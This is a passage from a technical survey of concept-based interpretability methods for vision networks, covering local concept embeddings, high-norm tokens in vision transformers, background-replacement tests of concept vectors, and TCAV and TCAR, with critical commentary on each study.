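Retrieval also changed with depth. In DETR, mAP@5 surprisingly fell from 0.73 in the second encoder block to 0.39 in the sixth. The team suggests that connections from earlier blocks let the network bypass the later ones, which may then specialise in particular detections. They note that DETR's developers had found diminishing returns from adding more blocks. But Net2Vec's mean IoU rose slightly over the same blocks, from 0.56 to 0.59. Its single vector per concept still worked for most images in the sixth block, even though the images' own LoCEs had become less alike. A concept can therefore have a shared representation even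 when its LoCEs vary widely. The LoCEs may have become less alike because self-attention had brought in more information about each scene, which gave every fit more ways to separate the object from its surroundings.

DETR's second encoder block is also sensitive to noise: salt-and-pepper noise on 1% of the pixels reduced the correlation between LoCEs from the original and noisy images to 0.40. Mikriukov and colleagues used this layer for their DETR clusters and searches but did not test whether such noise changes the clusters. Repeating the clustering on the noisy images would show how stable the clusters are.

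### Outliers

To find unusual examples of a concept, Mikriukov and colleagues add up the distances from each LoCE to all the others with the same label:

$$\Sigma L_2(v)=\sum_{v'\in V_C\setminus\{v\}}\|v-v'\|_2$$

They then rank the images by this sum and inspect those at the top. They found three main causes:

- **Bad masks.** One capybara mask covered only the animal's outline and left the inside empty.
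- **Partial views.** Some images lacked the usual features of the concept, such as a photograph labelled "person" that showed only a hand.
- **Unusual contexts.** These included capybara heads among other animals or people, distorted pictures of cats, and a cat and a dog together on a sofa.

The ranking is useful for checking a dataset because it picks out a few images that may need new labels. But some images always rank highest, even when a concept has no real outliers, and a small subconcept can rank as a set of outliers. Suppose 90 near cars have LoCEs at 0 on a line and 10 distant cars have theirs at 1. The sum of distances to the other LoCEs is 10 for each near car and 90 for each distant car, so the distant cars rank first even though their LoCEs are identical. Density-based methods, which the team proposes for future work, could recognise such a group because its members have close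 neighbours.

Mikriukov and colleagues assume that a network is also more likely to fail on these images, but they did not test whether concept outliers coincide with wrong predictions. There is no reason to expect this for outliers caused by bad masks, because the mask is not part of the network's input. A capybara with a faulty outline can be an extreme outlier even though the network processes the photograph normally. Errors are more plausible for outliers caused by partial views or unusual contexts. One could test the assumption by removing the images with bad masks, then comparing the error rates of high-ranking and low-ranking images of the same class and object size.

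### Grouping images by their active neurons

LoCEs require someone to choose a concept and outline it in every image. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) groups images without concept labels. It records only whether each neuron is active (1) or inactive (0), where a neuron is a single entry in a layer's activation maps. The resulting string of zeros and ones is the image's configuration. The distance between two images is the number of neurons whose states differ, so the distance between 1011 and 1001 is 1.

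The method starts from a target image and collects its nearest neighbours, usually five to ten images including the target. Among the neurons that are in the same state in all of these images, it selects those whose state is least common in the remaining images. If a neuron is active in all eight neighbours but in only 10% of the other images, the difference in frequency is 0.9, which makes it a strong candidate. Each neuron contributes to the objective separately, so choosing the neurons with the largest differences gives the best possible set. The method typically selects 9 to 15 neurons, and every image that matches the target on them belongs to the group. Chang and colleagues call this group's part of the activation space a Relaxed Decision Region.

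A group can contain images from different classes. One contained people holding a stick-like object, with images from the classes "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker". Another contained both dogs' legs and parallel bars.

For a numerical test, the team trained networks only to distinguish cats from dogs, then checked whether the groups corresponded to breeds. Purity is the share of a group that has the same breed as the target image. The scores are averages over 50 target images.

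| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| selected neurons, configuration distance | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| nearest neighbours, configuration distance | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| selected neurons, cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| selected neurons, Euclidean distance | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The networks apparently retained some information about breed, although their training didn't require it. Still, most images in a typical group were of a different breed from the target. Euclidean distance did worst, which is a reason to try other distances for LoCEs too. The result doesn't carry over directly, because Chang and colleagues compared activations, while LoCEs are fitted weights.

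Because the method uses no masks, it avoids errors in their outlines and can find groups that nobody has labeled. But it compares whole images, so the background can determine a group just as it can influence a LoCE. To find the relevant region, the researchers have to interpret the activation maps of the selected channels. They did this for a French bulldog that a network had classified as a saluki, a long-legged hunting dog, and concluded that long legs had caused the mistake. The shared neurons support this reading, but changing their activations and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test.

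### Concept distributions since 2025

*Concept Retrieval* (2025) uses distributions differently, to look for concepts among the neighbours of a single image. For each neighbour, the method computes its similarity to all the others and checks whether the scores form two separate bell curves. If they do, the smaller group with higher similarity becomes the concept set. The method selects the neighbour whose scores separate most clearly, so it has an explicit criterion for a gap, unlike the car trees, which were cut by hand.

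In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) score each transformer token by the dot product of its vector and a concept vector, then compare tokens inside labelled regions with tokens from images that lack the concept. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside the regions scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. Most of a car's tokens, for example, may score no higher for "car" than ordinary background does. Yet most images of a concept had at least one token with a very high score.

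Goldberg and colleagues trace this pattern to attention heads that both look for a concept and strengthen it. In a simplified model of such a head, the gap $\Delta$ between two tokens' scores grows from layer *l* to the next according to

$$\Delta^{(l+1)}=\left(1+\lambda\gamma\bar V^{(l)}\right)\Delta^{(l)}$$

where $\gamma$ is how strongly the head looks for the concept, $\lambda$ is how strongly it writes the concept back, and $\bar V$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. When a few tokens already stand out at the top, the gaps among high scores grow fastest. This eventually stops, as attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the others receive nearly equal updates.

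Goldberg and colleagues used the highest token score in an image to detect whether a concept was present anywhere in it. They tested this on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. On MS COCO, the highest score reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging all the tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed detections and false alarms. Detection usually worked best when the threshold was set so that only the top 5–10% of tokens inside the concept's regions exceeded it.

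This also complicates LoCEs, which are fitted to every position in a mask. If only a few positions carry a clear signal for the concept, the fit may have to use other features, such as the object's colour or its contrast with the background, to fill in the rest of the object. However, Goldberg and colleagues measured the scores with one concept vector for all images, so some of the weak tokens may encode the concept in a way that this vector misses. To locate concepts, they replaced the shared vector with the average of the strongest tokens in each image. On MS COCO, this matched or improved the accuracy of all nine heatmap methods they tried.

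*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) builds subconcepts into the network instead of looking for them afterwards. A concept can have subconcepts such as "contains apples" and "contains pears". The network estimates a probability $\hat p_j$ and a vector $\hat c_j$ for each subconcept, then adds the vectors, weighted by their probabilities, to get the parent concept's vector, $\sum_j \hat p_j \hat c_j$. An image with apples and an image with pears can therefore have different vectors for the same parent concept.

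*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) still reduces each concept's cluster of image vectors to one point, and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy by the cosine similarity between points. This makes it easy to compare many concepts, but the distance between two points doesn't show whether their clusters overlap. If two centres are 1 apart, the clusters are separate when all the images lie within 0.1 of their centre, but may overlap heavily when the images are spread over a distance of 2.

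## The background test: moving objects to new surroundings

Among the local concept embeddings, skiers and tennis players formed separate groups and boats lay close to elephants, but these patterns could come from the surrounding snow, courts and water rather than the objects themselves. One can test this directly by cutting an object out of its photograph, pasting it onto a different background and checking how its concept vector changes. Schwalbe and colleagues did this in 2025 for more than 50 concepts in seven networks.

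Moving objects to new surroundings tests for background bias, which occurs when a concept's representation or detection depends on what surrounds the object. This bias can arise even when the mask follows the object's outline perfectly, because receptive fields and self-attention carry information about the surroundings into the object's positions, and because the fit contrasts the object with its background.

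Ordinary test images can easily fail to reveal reliance on the background. Vitry et al. give the example of Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of background correlates with the type of bird. A network that relies on the background can still do well on held-out images if they have the same correlation. Likewise, a vector for "cow" may look reliable if all the training and test photographs of cows show pastures.

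### Background patches that describe the whole image

In some vision transformers, a few patch tokens mostly stop describing their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found this in DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. In its giant version, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, mainly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

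Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to find out what the outliers contain. The models predicted a token's position in the image correctly for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. Outliers did better when a single token had to represent the whole image. In a test on types of aircraft, the models were 79.1% accurate with a random outlier and 17.1% accurate with a random normal token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy was 69.0% with an outlier and 65.8% with a normal token.

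This is a problem for concept segmentation because a patch of empty wall may carry information about the cat in front of it, even though the ground-truth mask labels the patch as background. The outlier's large norm can make its weighted sum very large, so the predicted mask may include a piece of wall.

Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training the transformer with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. With registers, DINOv2's score in a test of finding objects without labels on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but the score of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell slightly from 38.8 to 37.1. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and moved their high values into an extra token without retraining the network.

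The effect varies between networks. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments and found outliers in some small models as well as large ones. In small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, which learned from labels, classifying ImageNet images from an outlier token was about 10 percentage points more accurate than from a normal token. The advantage was only 2 points in a SWIN model, and outliers did worse than normal tokens in PVT, which, like SWIN, shrinks its grid with depth.

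Registers also don't stop information about the object from spreading. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) looked for the patch whose token was most similar to the class token and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object. For a ResNet, they used the average over all positions in place of the class token.

| Network | Images where the most similar patch is inside the box |
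|---|---|
| ResNet | 68.4% |
| ViT | 42.7% |
| ViT with registers | 41.5% |

Masking the half of the patches most similar to the class token hardly affected a ViT's accuracy, whereas masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The network evidently needs the object's pixels but stores much of the information from them at background positions. When Shi and colleagues restricted self-attention to small windows in every layer of a small ViT, the share of images in which the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so long-range attention also helps with classification.

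Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, attribute part of the leakage to patches that read from the class token. They illustrate this with a simplified transformer in which each layer adds an attention-weighted average of all tokens to every patch token:

$$h_i' = h_i + a_{iC}\,h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}\,h_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of patch *i*, $h_C$ is that of the class token, and the attention weights $a_{iC}$ and $a_{ij}$ sum to 1. The class token is assumed to keep its direction and double in length, so $h_C' = 2h_C$. Subtracting this from the patch's new vector gives

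$$h_i' - h_C' = (h_i - h_C) + \sum_j a_{ij}\,(h_j - h_C)$$

If every patch gives the class token an attention weight of at least ε, the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to at most 1 − ε. The largest distance between a patch and the class token then grows by a factor of at most 2 − ε per layer, while the class token's length grows by a factor of 2. Relative to that length, the largest distance ρ must shrink:

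$$\rho' \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho$$

With ε = 0.1, it falls to at most 29% of its initial value over 24 layers. The model leaves out most of what a real layer does, and it doesn't explain why only some patches become outliers.

The experiment on a real network is better evidence. In the large version of DINOv2, Ma and colleagues selected background patches that received more attention from the class token than any object patch did. These patches' attention to the class token peaked at layer 15, before their norms rose sharply. When the researchers stopped all patches from attending to the class token, the average norm of the selected patches fell by 76.3%, from 523 to 124. That was still 2.5 times the norm of ordinary background patches, so the high norms must have other causes too.

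In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) disagree that outliers mainly hold image-wide information. They found that features from outlier tokens mostly described texture and background, and that removing the most active features reduced the similarity to the network's original representations by only 0.31%. However, they used the small version of DINOv2 and defined outliers as the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms in layer 8, which would select tokens even in a network without real outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in that model's output, so the tokens Varma and colleagues studied may be ordinary background patches.

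### Engine rooms, mosaics and generated scenes

Schwalbe and colleagues took their objects from two datasets with masks. They used 10 training and 10 test images from each of the 50 classes in ImageNetS50, and 50 training and 20 test images from each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC. They examined an early, a middle and a late layer in each of seven networks: the six from the LoCE study and VGG16, an older CNN.

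They replaced the backgrounds in three ways:

- **Scene photographs.** These came from Places205, a collection of 205 types of scene, and formed ten groups such as "road" (crosswalks and highways), "field" (golf courses and wheat fields) and "machinery" (engine rooms).
- **Voronoi mosaics.** The program scattered eight random points over the image and assigned every pixel to the nearest point. It then filled each of the eight resulting cells with a cutout from a scene photograph.
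- **Generated backgrounds.** An image generator produced 100 pictures for each of several themes, including jungle, desert, outer space and abstract patterns.

Schwalbe and colleagues kept the networks unchanged throughout. They first fitted concept vectors to the original photographs and tested them on images with the objects pasted onto new backgrounds. A drop in IoU on this test has two main possible causes. The concept data may be biased. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, for example, the vector can fit them without separating cows from engine rooms. Alternatively, the network may give cows and machinery such similar activations that no weighted sum can separate them.

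Fitting new vectors to images with random backgrounds helps distinguish these causes, because it changes the concept data but not the network. Suppose a vector for "boat" has an IoU of 0.45 on average and 0.28 in engine rooms. If a vector fitted on random backgrounds reaches 0.43 in engine rooms, the original concept data caused most of the gap. If its IoU is still near 0.28, the more likely cause is the network's activations or the limits of a linear model.

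### Which backgrounds lowered the scores

The next table shows how the IoU of Net2Vec vectors from the original photographs changed on different backgrounds. The changes are relative to the same concept's score on a mixture of all scene groups, so a 37.9% fall from an IoU of 0.40 leaves 0.25. The values are averages over the late layers of the seven networks.

| Concept | Machinery | Road | Water | Field |
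|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | −37.9% | −10.9% | +14.0% | +18.0% |
| bicycle | −35.0% | +0.3% | +11.6% | +10.9% |
| train | −32.5% | −4.9% | +6.4% | +14.8% |
| car | −27.5% | −6.8% | +5.4% | +10.9% |
| cat | −0.3% | +2.1% | −1.1% | −1.9% |

Engine rooms were difficult for almost every concept. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that the rooms' rich texture is the reason, and pipes and metal frames do have many shapes that could falsely match a vector for bicycles or trains. The "machinery" group contains only engine rooms, so the result may not apply to machinery in general.

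Other changes depended on the concept. Indoors, cats scored 8.4% above their average, while trains scored 22.8% below theirs. Schwalbe and colleagues attribute some of these biases to a Clever Hans effect, in which the vector uses a familiar background as evidence for the object.

A familiar background can also help in the opposite way. Most photographs of cats show interiors, so a vector for "cat" has to learn negative weights for sofas and carpets. Those weights keep indoor backgrounds out of the predicted mask, but they may not exclude a forest. This is why the local vector from the cat-and-sofa photograph marked a dog as a cat.

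Fields and badlands are probably easy to separate from most objects because they are plain backgrounds, so the gains on fields don't seem to require a Clever Hans effect. Schwalbe and colleagues use that effect to explain why foxes, pianos and park benches do better on fields and open land. But boats gained more on fields than on water, and a vector for "boat" is unlikely to encode an association with wheat.

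### Animals on roads

Schwalbe and colleagues warn that concept vectors detect wild animals less well on roads, which could be dangerous in applications such as automated driving. Their results give little support for this claim. These are the changes for five animals, again relative to each animal's average over all scene groups.

| Animal | Road, Net2Vec | Road, GloCE | Indoors, Net2Vec | Machinery, Net2Vec |
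|---|---|---|---|---|
| red fox | −0.9% | −2.4% | −10.0% | −15.4% |
| wild boar | +0.7% | +0.1% | −6.9% | −12.3% |
| African elephant | −2.2% | −2.8% | −12.6% | −15.8% |
| cow | +0.2% | +0.5% | −19.1% | −17.9% |
| sheep | +1.2% | −2.2% | −7.4% | −10.4% |

A 2.8% fall from an IoU of 0.45 is about 0.01. The large drops occur with engine-room and indoor backgrounds, where a driver is unlikely to see an elephant. Road backgrounds lowered the Net2Vec scores of 15 of the 20 PASCAL VOC concepts, but the median change was only −1.6%, compared with −17% for machinery backgrounds. The largest falls on roads were for boats and bottles.

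Moving the animals from their original photographs to a new background lowered the IoU, and roads had about the same effect as the average background. On roads, the IoU was about 8% lower for foxes and 14% lower for sheep than in the original photographs. This comparison makes the warning look stronger, but the IoU was also 7% and 15% lower on the mixture of all backgrounds.

### Cut edges and hidden objects

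Part of that harm may come from the pasting itself. A pasted sheep can have a hard edge, the wrong lighting or an impossible size, and any of these could alter the network's activations. Even when sheep were pasted onto fields, which are fairly similar to pastures, the IoU for sheep was 9% lower than in the original photographs. To isolate the effect of pasting, researchers could move each sheep to another photograph of a pasture, taken from a similar distance and in similar light. Any drop in IoU would then be mostly due to pasting, since the surroundings would still be familiar.

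Pasting can also make the task easier, since it removes the clutter around an object. Net2Vec's IoU was 18.1% lower for bottles and 17.0% lower for chairs on the original photographs than on the mixture of pasted backgrounds. A test on pasted images can therefore overstate or understate how well a vector works on real ones.

Labels are another source of error. The mask marks only the pasted object, so if the new background already contains the same kind of object, a vector that correctly detects both scores lower, even though the background hasn't biased the vector. This probably happened with potted plants, whose IoU fell by 16.5% on botanical backgrounds such as formal gardens and orchards. It may also explain why cars, streetcars and street signs did worse on roads, where such objects are usually found.

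Schwalbe and colleagues tried to filter out backgrounds that might contain the concept, but they acknowledge that the filter makes mistakes. Without the filter, they saw the same trends with lower IoUs. They think label noise can't fully explain the drops for street signs and streetcars, but checking this would require masks for the objects in the background photographs. They suggest using scene datasets that already have such masks, which would solve the problem.

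### Fitting new vectors on random backgrounds

When Schwalbe and colleagues fitted vectors on random backgrounds, both Net2Vec and GloCE improved on pasted test images and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. The improvement appeared at every depth, most clearly in early layers. Using 32 new backgrounds per training image helped no more than using one. The mosaics had no clear advantage over simple scene photographs, although they contain more varied surroundings.

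The networks were the same, so the recovery is good evidence that the original concept data caused part of the problem. Results for cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people consistently improved a lot, and Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that the original training images for these concepts probably had biased backgrounds. For cows, the test by scene type would not have revealed a problem with roads, because the road score was already average.

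Vectors fitted to pasted images might also respond to cut edges, which would raise their scores on pasted test images without reducing background bias. Real photographs have no cut edges, so a vector that relied heavily on those edges should score lower on real photographs, and the new vectors mostly did not. Testing the vectors on real photographs of unusual scenes, such as cows on a motorway, would avoid the problem.

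Schwalbe and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves, calculating the cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept and layer from original, scene, mosaic and generated backgrounds. The vectors differed substantially across all four kinds of background, though those from scene and mosaic backgrounds, which use the same collection of photographs, were slightly more similar. LoCEs differed much more than Net2Vec vectors, but averaging them into a GloCE removed most of the additional difference. This fits the idea that a LoCE records how an object contrasts with one particular background.

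As in the noise test on LoCEs, these similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. The only reference value in the comparison is each vector's similarity to itself, which is always 1, but even two vectors fitted on different random selections from the same scenes would differ somewhat. The similarity between two such vectors would be a better baseline, and only differences beyond it would be due to the type of background.

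In this study, GloCE had a slightly higher IoU than Net2Vec at every depth, whereas in the LoCE study it had a lower IoU in the last compared layer of all six networks.

| Method | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloCE | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Net2Vec | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

These are averages over concepts and networks, with standard deviations of about 0.25. Longer training did not change the order. The switch to a weighted cross-entropy loss may have helped GloCE, and the images were also different, so it is too early to rank the two methods in general.

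Schwalbe and colleagues found similar trends in all seven networks, both CNNs and transformers. This suggests common causes, such as biased concept data, difficult backgrounds or the pasting itself. If self-attention's mixing of patches were the main cause of background bias, the transformers should have shown more of it than the CNNs.

### When the surroundings are useful

Removing the background's influence isn't always desirable. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that debugging often requires asking contrastive questions, such as how the features that separate a cat from a sofa change when a dog is also present. A vector that works on every background can't show this change. Randomising the backgrounds would also discard the information they need to find cats beside monitors.

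They also point out that random backgrounds can make images less realistic and less faithful to the training data. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a vector that ignores water only partly captures how the network represents boats. Ordinary heatmaps may not reveal this dependence either. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) report in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that heatmaps for segmentation and detection networks typically resemble the predicted mask or box, so they add little to the prediction.

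Whether a vector should encode context therefore depends on its use. A search engine for photographs should take account of the monitor beside the cat. A safety system that checks for animals on a road should work on any road, so it needs training images with varied backgrounds. A researcher who wants to know whether the network relies on context could fit one vector to the original photographs and another to images with varied backgrounds, then compare them, since the first vector reflects both how the network uses context and how people tend to photograph the object.

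Neither kind of vector shows whether the network makes mistakes on unusual backgrounds. A vector for "fox" can miss a fox in an engine room while the classifier still names it correctly, because the classifier head uses different weights. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found could help construct images on which a network fails. Piekarek and Szyc's *ImageNet-BG* (2025), a dataset of 434,121 images for testing classifiers on changed backgrounds, could be used to find out. Fitting concept vectors to the objects in these images would show whether the backgrounds that lower a vector's IoU also cause the classifier to make more mistakes.

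## Concept activation vectors: whether the classifier uses a concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether a prediction uses a concept by measuring how the class score changes when the activations move slightly towards that concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed it as a post-hoc method for any concept that a user can illustrate with example images (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017).

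### From example images to a score

To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects images of striped things and a set of random images, then runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. TCAV treats the layer's activations as one long list, so a grid of width *w* and height *h* with *c* channels gives *whc* numbers. A linear classifier learns to separate the striped images from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. Unlike a Net2Vec vector, a CAV comes from whole images and has a weight for every channel at every position.

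The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ in image $x$ is the rate at which the class score changes along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into the score for class $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

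$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the zebra score is $2a_1-a_2^2$, and the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). The gradient is $(2, -2a_2)$, so the sensitivity is $1.6-1.2a_2$.

| Zebra image | $a_2$ | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| second | 0.5 | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| third | 1 | (2, −2) | 0.4 |
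| fourth | 2 | (2, −4) | −0.8 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller, because the score depends only on their signs.

The example needs the squared term because if the score depended linearly on the activations, the gradient would be the same for every image, and a single CAV could only have a TCAV score of 0 or 1. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) therefore skip layers with no non-linear step after them.

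### The comparison with random concepts

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. The baseline is 0.5 because swapping two random sets reverses the vector, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. Nicolson and colleagues measure the baseline with random CAVs instead of assuming it, and usually find a value close to 0.5.

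The test filters out some false results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. However, a statistically significant effect can still be small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a mean of 0.54 over 500 runs is about three standard errors above the baseline of 0.5. The repetitions also change only the random images, so if most of the striped examples were photographed on grass, all 500 vectors could partly represent grass.

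Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate how much the picture mattered. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a one-word caption at the bottom. The caption always matched the class in one training set, while random words replaced some or all of the captions in the others. Accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how much each network relied on the picture. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it varied with the training captions. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

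### Sensitivity and cause

A high TCAV score means that a tiny step towards the concept raises the class score in most images of the class. The concept may still have contributed almost nothing to the predictions. Suppose the zebra score is $10m+0.01s$, where $m$ measures the mane and $s$ the stripes. A CAV that points along $s$ gives stripes a TCAV score of 1, the same score the mane would get from a CAV along $m$.

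TCAV can also miss a concept that the classifier uses. If the zebra score is $\min(s,1)$, it stops rising once $s$ reaches 1. A zebra with $s=2$ has a sensitivity of zero, so it doesn't count towards the TCAV score, although removing its stripes would reduce the zebra score from 1 to 0.

Sensitivity also doesn't require the concept to be in the image. A photograph that shows only a zebra's hooves may have a positive sensitivity to stripes because adding stripes would raise the zebra score. Sensitivity is measured along the CAV, so the result applies to whatever the vector represents, which may differ from its label.

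### What whole-image labels leave out

Without masks, a CAV can pick up whatever often appears with the concept. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it with Elements, a dataset of artificial images that each show four simple objects with various shapes, colours and textures.

They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes combined freely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, only triangles could be red and every triangle was red. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version and was slightly positive in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the similarity between two CAVs for the same concept.

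For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers in the first version, but in the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But the network could use red and still classify all of these images correctly, because every striped red object in the second version is a triangle, which makes colour reliable extra evidence. Testing the network on striped red squares, which were not in its training data, would show whether colour affects its predictions.

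CAVs can also encode the absence of other concepts. In Elements, the vectors for red, blue and green pointed partly away from each other because an object has only one colour. A high score for "red" may therefore arise partly because blue counts against the class. On ImageNet, the vector for "sidewalk" was similar to the one for "hedge" because many hedge photographs also showed a path or road.

Location can enter a CAV as well. To see where a vector's weights lie, Nicolson and colleagues calculate its length at each grid position:

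$$N_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_k v_{ijk}^2}$$

CAVs trained on objects in the left half of the image had most of their weight on the left. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the scores for "striped left" and "triangle left" were high, while those for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from the baseline. Such CAVs are useful for testing whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. However, the map of weights is the same for every photograph, so it can't outline the stripes in a particular one.

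Ordinary CAVs also had uneven spatial patterns, which varied with the choice of random images and disappeared only in the average over many vectors. This is likely because a CAV has so many weights, about 100,000 for a layer with a 7 × 7 grid and 2,048 channels, that many different boundaries can separate a few hundred example images.

### Different layers, different answers

TCAV scores can also contradict each other between layers. Let $f$ turn the activations $a$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one, and let $J(a)$ be the matrix of its derivatives. By the chain rule, the sensitivity along a vector $u$ in the earlier layer is

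$$\nabla h_1(a)\cdot u=\nabla h_2(f(a))\cdot J(a)u$$

The earlier layer's result therefore has to match the later layer's result along $J(a)u$, but it need not match the result along the CAV that a new classifier finds in the later layer. $J(a)$ also changes from image to image, so in general no single vector in the later layer corresponds to $u$ for all images.

In Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although both layers encoded shapes accurately. In a ResNet-50, "striped" raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but showed no effect in earlier layers. In 23% of the concept–class pairs in Elements and 14% of those tested on ImageNet, the concept's influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to its influence in the rest.

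Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, but their skin cancer example shows that agreement between layers is not enough. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for features that dermatologists look for. With random images as negative examples, the CAV classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Using images in which an expert had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to 60–75%. Still, many TCAV scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for malignancy, as a doctor would expect.

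The vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores. They suspect that the shared negative images caused the similarity. This makes sense, because the easiest way to separate either concept from images without vascular structures is to detect vascular structures of any kind. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs would suit this case better, because they use examples of one concept as the negative set for another. A classifier trained to separate regular from irregular structures would have to find the difference between them.

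### Regions of activation space

Like Net2Vec, TCAV can't represent a concept that a layer encodes non-linearly. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with four animal classes. Suppose that, in activation space, tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the others, but no line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

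Their method replaces the single direction with a region that can be curved or have several parts. It starts from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. With $n$ positive examples $p_i$ and $n$ negative examples $q_i$, the concept density at a point $a$ is

$$\rho(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a,p_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a,q_i)$$

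With one example per animal and the kernel $\kappa(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2}$, the density of "striped" is about 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.48 at the other two. In practice, a support vector classifier determines the region, using only some of the examples to define its boundary. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

Each point in activation space represents the activations of a whole image, so a region of that space corresponds to a set of images, not to an area within an image. To find the relevant pixels, Crabbé and van der Schaar apply heatmap methods to the concept density.

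The scores were tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), heartbeat recordings (ECG) and photographs of birds (CUB). The table gives the correlation between each score and the share of a class's examples that have the concept.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR because TCAV was not designed to measure how common a concept is. TCAR doesn't involve the class score. A separate, perfect stripe detector would also correlate perfectly with the share of striped images, even if the classifier did not use stripes. TCAR therefore tests whether a layer encodes a concept but does not show whether the prediction uses it.

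Even the evidence that a layer encodes a concept is incomplete, because Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that they could clearly associate with the classes. In a late layer, where images of the same class lie close together, a flexible concept classifier could simply learn to label the tiger and zebra clusters as striped. Testing this classifier on a striped animal from a class it had not been fitted to would help show whether the layer represents stripes more generally.

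### Maps and amounts in Visual-TCAV

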